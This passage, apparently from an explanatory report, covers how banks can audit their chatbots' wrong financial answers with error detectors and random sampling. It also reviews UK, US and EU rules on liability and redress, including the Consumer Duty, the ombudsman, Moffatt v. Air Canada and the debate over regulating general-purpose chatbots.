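In the last row, staff read about 12 correct answers for each wrong one and may start approving flagged answers without checking them properly. A detector that caught every error would raise the share of flagged answers that are wrong from 7% to only 9%. A detector that still caught 80% of errors but cleared 99% of correct answers would raise it to 45%. When errors are rare, the bank should usually work on reducing false alarms first.

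Counting only the flagged errors also understates the error rate. Staff who read only the 1,420 flagged answers would find 480 errors and might report a rate of 4.8% instead of 6%. They should also read a random sample of the answers that the detector cleared. Of the 8,580 cleared answers, 120 are wrong, so a sample of 500 would contain about seven errors. From those seven, the bank would estimate that the detector had missed between about 60 and 250 errors, for an overall rate of 5.4% to 7.3%.

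Reading 1,420 answers the detector flagged and 500 it cleared finds about 487 errors, compared with about 115 from reading 1,920 answers chosen at random. At three minutes per answer, either review takes 96 hours. The detector also helps staff reach affected customers in time, for example while they can still withdraw from a loan.

### Rules that bind the bank

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in consumer finance for the FCA's board, notes that an AI system has no legal personality in UK law, so a customer can't sue it. The FCA holds firms responsible for AI services even when another company supplies them, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). A bank might try to recover its losses from the supplier, but Chen notes that many AI providers limit their liability by contract.

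The main binding rule in the UK is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to communicate so that customers can make properly informed decisions. It covers a bank's explanation of a savings rate even when that explanation isn't regulated advice. Under the separate Senior Managers Regime, named executives are personally accountable and need to show that they took reasonable steps to prevent failures. The law firm WilmerHale's guide *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) concludes that firms should test AI outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm, and document the tests and any fixes. These audit records would therefore be part of a bank's defence.

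The Consumer Duty doesn't give customers a right to sue. A customer who loses money because of a wrong answer complains to the bank first. If the bank rejects the complaint or hasn't resolved it within eight weeks, the customer can usually go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. A saved copy of the conversation would help the customer's case.

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Act bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. A statement can be deceptive without intent if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. A chatbot's wrong loan rate could meet that test. Customers can't sue under this act, so they depend on regulators and state attorneys general to enforce it, or on other federal and state laws.

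The EU's AI Act requires most chatbots to make clear that they are AI systems, unless this is obvious. Its accuracy requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness but generally not a chatbot that explains how a loan works. EU Directive 2023/2673, which covers financial services sold at a distance, is more directly relevant. It requires sellers to explain proposed contracts adequately. If a seller uses online tools such as chatbots, customers can ask for a person before they sign.

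The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer about money is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). According to the airline's chatbot, a passenger could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind courts in Canada or elsewhere, but a bank that blamed its chatbot would face the same objection, that a company is responsible for its chatbot's answers.

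### Guidance and recommendations

Much of what regulators have published about AI in finance adds no new duties. In October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, which EconoTimes reports introduce no new requirements. The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). They draw partly on AI Live Testing, a programme in which firms test AI systems with the regulator's support. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each and promised an evaluation report.

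TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, a submission from the finance industry's lobby group, reports that members want guidance on how existing rules apply to particular uses of AI, but that some worry examples will come to be treated as rules. Examples can matter even without legal force, because a bank that ignored them would find it harder to argue that it took reasonable steps.

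Mills made seven priority recommendations in July 2026. One includes a proposal that the FCA strengthen its expectations for monitoring, with testing that continues after launch and controls that detect when a system moves outside expected bounds. The review notes that one-time checks don't always deal well with hallucinations or changing models, which supports repeated testing and live sampling. Insurance Journal points out that the FCA isn't bound to act on the recommendations.

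In the United States, FINRA, which oversees brokers, included generative AI in the annual oversight report it published in December 2025. FINRA's oversight reports don't create new legal requirements, so Chen's wording is too strong in saying that firms "must" now set up pre-approval processes and ensure that people review outputs for customers. But FINRA's existing rules are binding, and they already bar brokers from making false or misleading statements to customers, whatever software writes them. FINRA doesn't supervise banks' ordinary savings and loan business, so for most bank chatbots its report is only a useful model.

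### Whether to regulate general chatbots

A customer who gets the same wrong answer from ChatGPT has much weaker protection. The FCA says that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, but that tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. Mills notes that consumer protection law may provide redress in some cases, but there is no formal complaints route like the one for banks.

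In Yonder's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 UK consumers in April 2026, only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to redress if investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool went wrong. Among those who already used AI for their finances, 41% thought they had at least one protection that doesn't exist. Regular users who trusted AI tools not to mislead them, and so were more likely to believe a confident error, were also about twice as likely as more sceptical ones to think they could complain (39% against 18%).

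Supporters of regulation argue that companies with similar influence over customers should have similar duties. A general chatbot can recommend a particular pension choice based on someone's age, income and savings, while a bank would need authorisation to do the same. Mills warns that this difference could put regulated firms at a disadvantage, and that paid placement and referral fees could make chatbots more like financial intermediaries. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, questions whether these tools fall outside the current law at all, though he accepts there are "genuine legal complications".

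UK law regulates particular activities carried on "by way of business", whatever technology a firm uses. A company that sells access to a general chatbot might be in the business of giving financial advice, or only of supplying software that customers sometimes ask about pensions. Mills recommended that the FCA examine this question within three to six months. The FCA could then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the law, or leave things as they are.

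The FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said in October 2026 that the regulator would not advocate a change in the law on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). The main argument against new legislation is that it could reduce access to financial help. Only about 9% of UK consumers receive traditional financial advice, and a chatbot may be the only help that many others can afford. If its maker were liable for every wrong answer, the easiest response might be to make the chatbot refuse money questions, and users would lose the correct answers too. Most users in Yonder's survey also said they checked AI suggestions elsewhere, and between 14% and 25% followed them, depending on the product.

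The government's response is to help banks and pension providers offer more guidance themselves. In *Financial Services*, a ministerial reply to a question about Which?'s chatbot tests, Livermore (2025) pointed to a new system called targeted support, which lets authorised firms suggest products or actions to groups of customers in similar circumstances. If banks use small models to deliver these suggestions, more of the models' errors will directly affect customers' decisions, which will strengthen the case for auditing the models.

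The FCA has asked AI companies for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", according to *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026). A disclaimer could correct the false belief that the ombudsman will help, but it won't help anyone spot a wrong answer if it appears under right and wrong answers alike.

There is a stronger case for a complaints route than for treating every chatbot company as a financial adviser. A complaints route would directly address the gap in redress without requiring the company to vet each answer in advance. It would still need a way to decide which wrong answers deserve compensation, and probably new legislation.

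Some phone apps fall between banks and general chatbots. Suppose a budgeting app and a bank's app use the same 3-billion-parameter model, and both wrongly tell a customer on day five that it is too late to withdraw from a loan. The bank's customer can complain to the bank and then to the ombudsman. If the budgeting app only explains financial terms and its maker isn't an authorised firm, its user probably can't take a complaint to the ombudsman.
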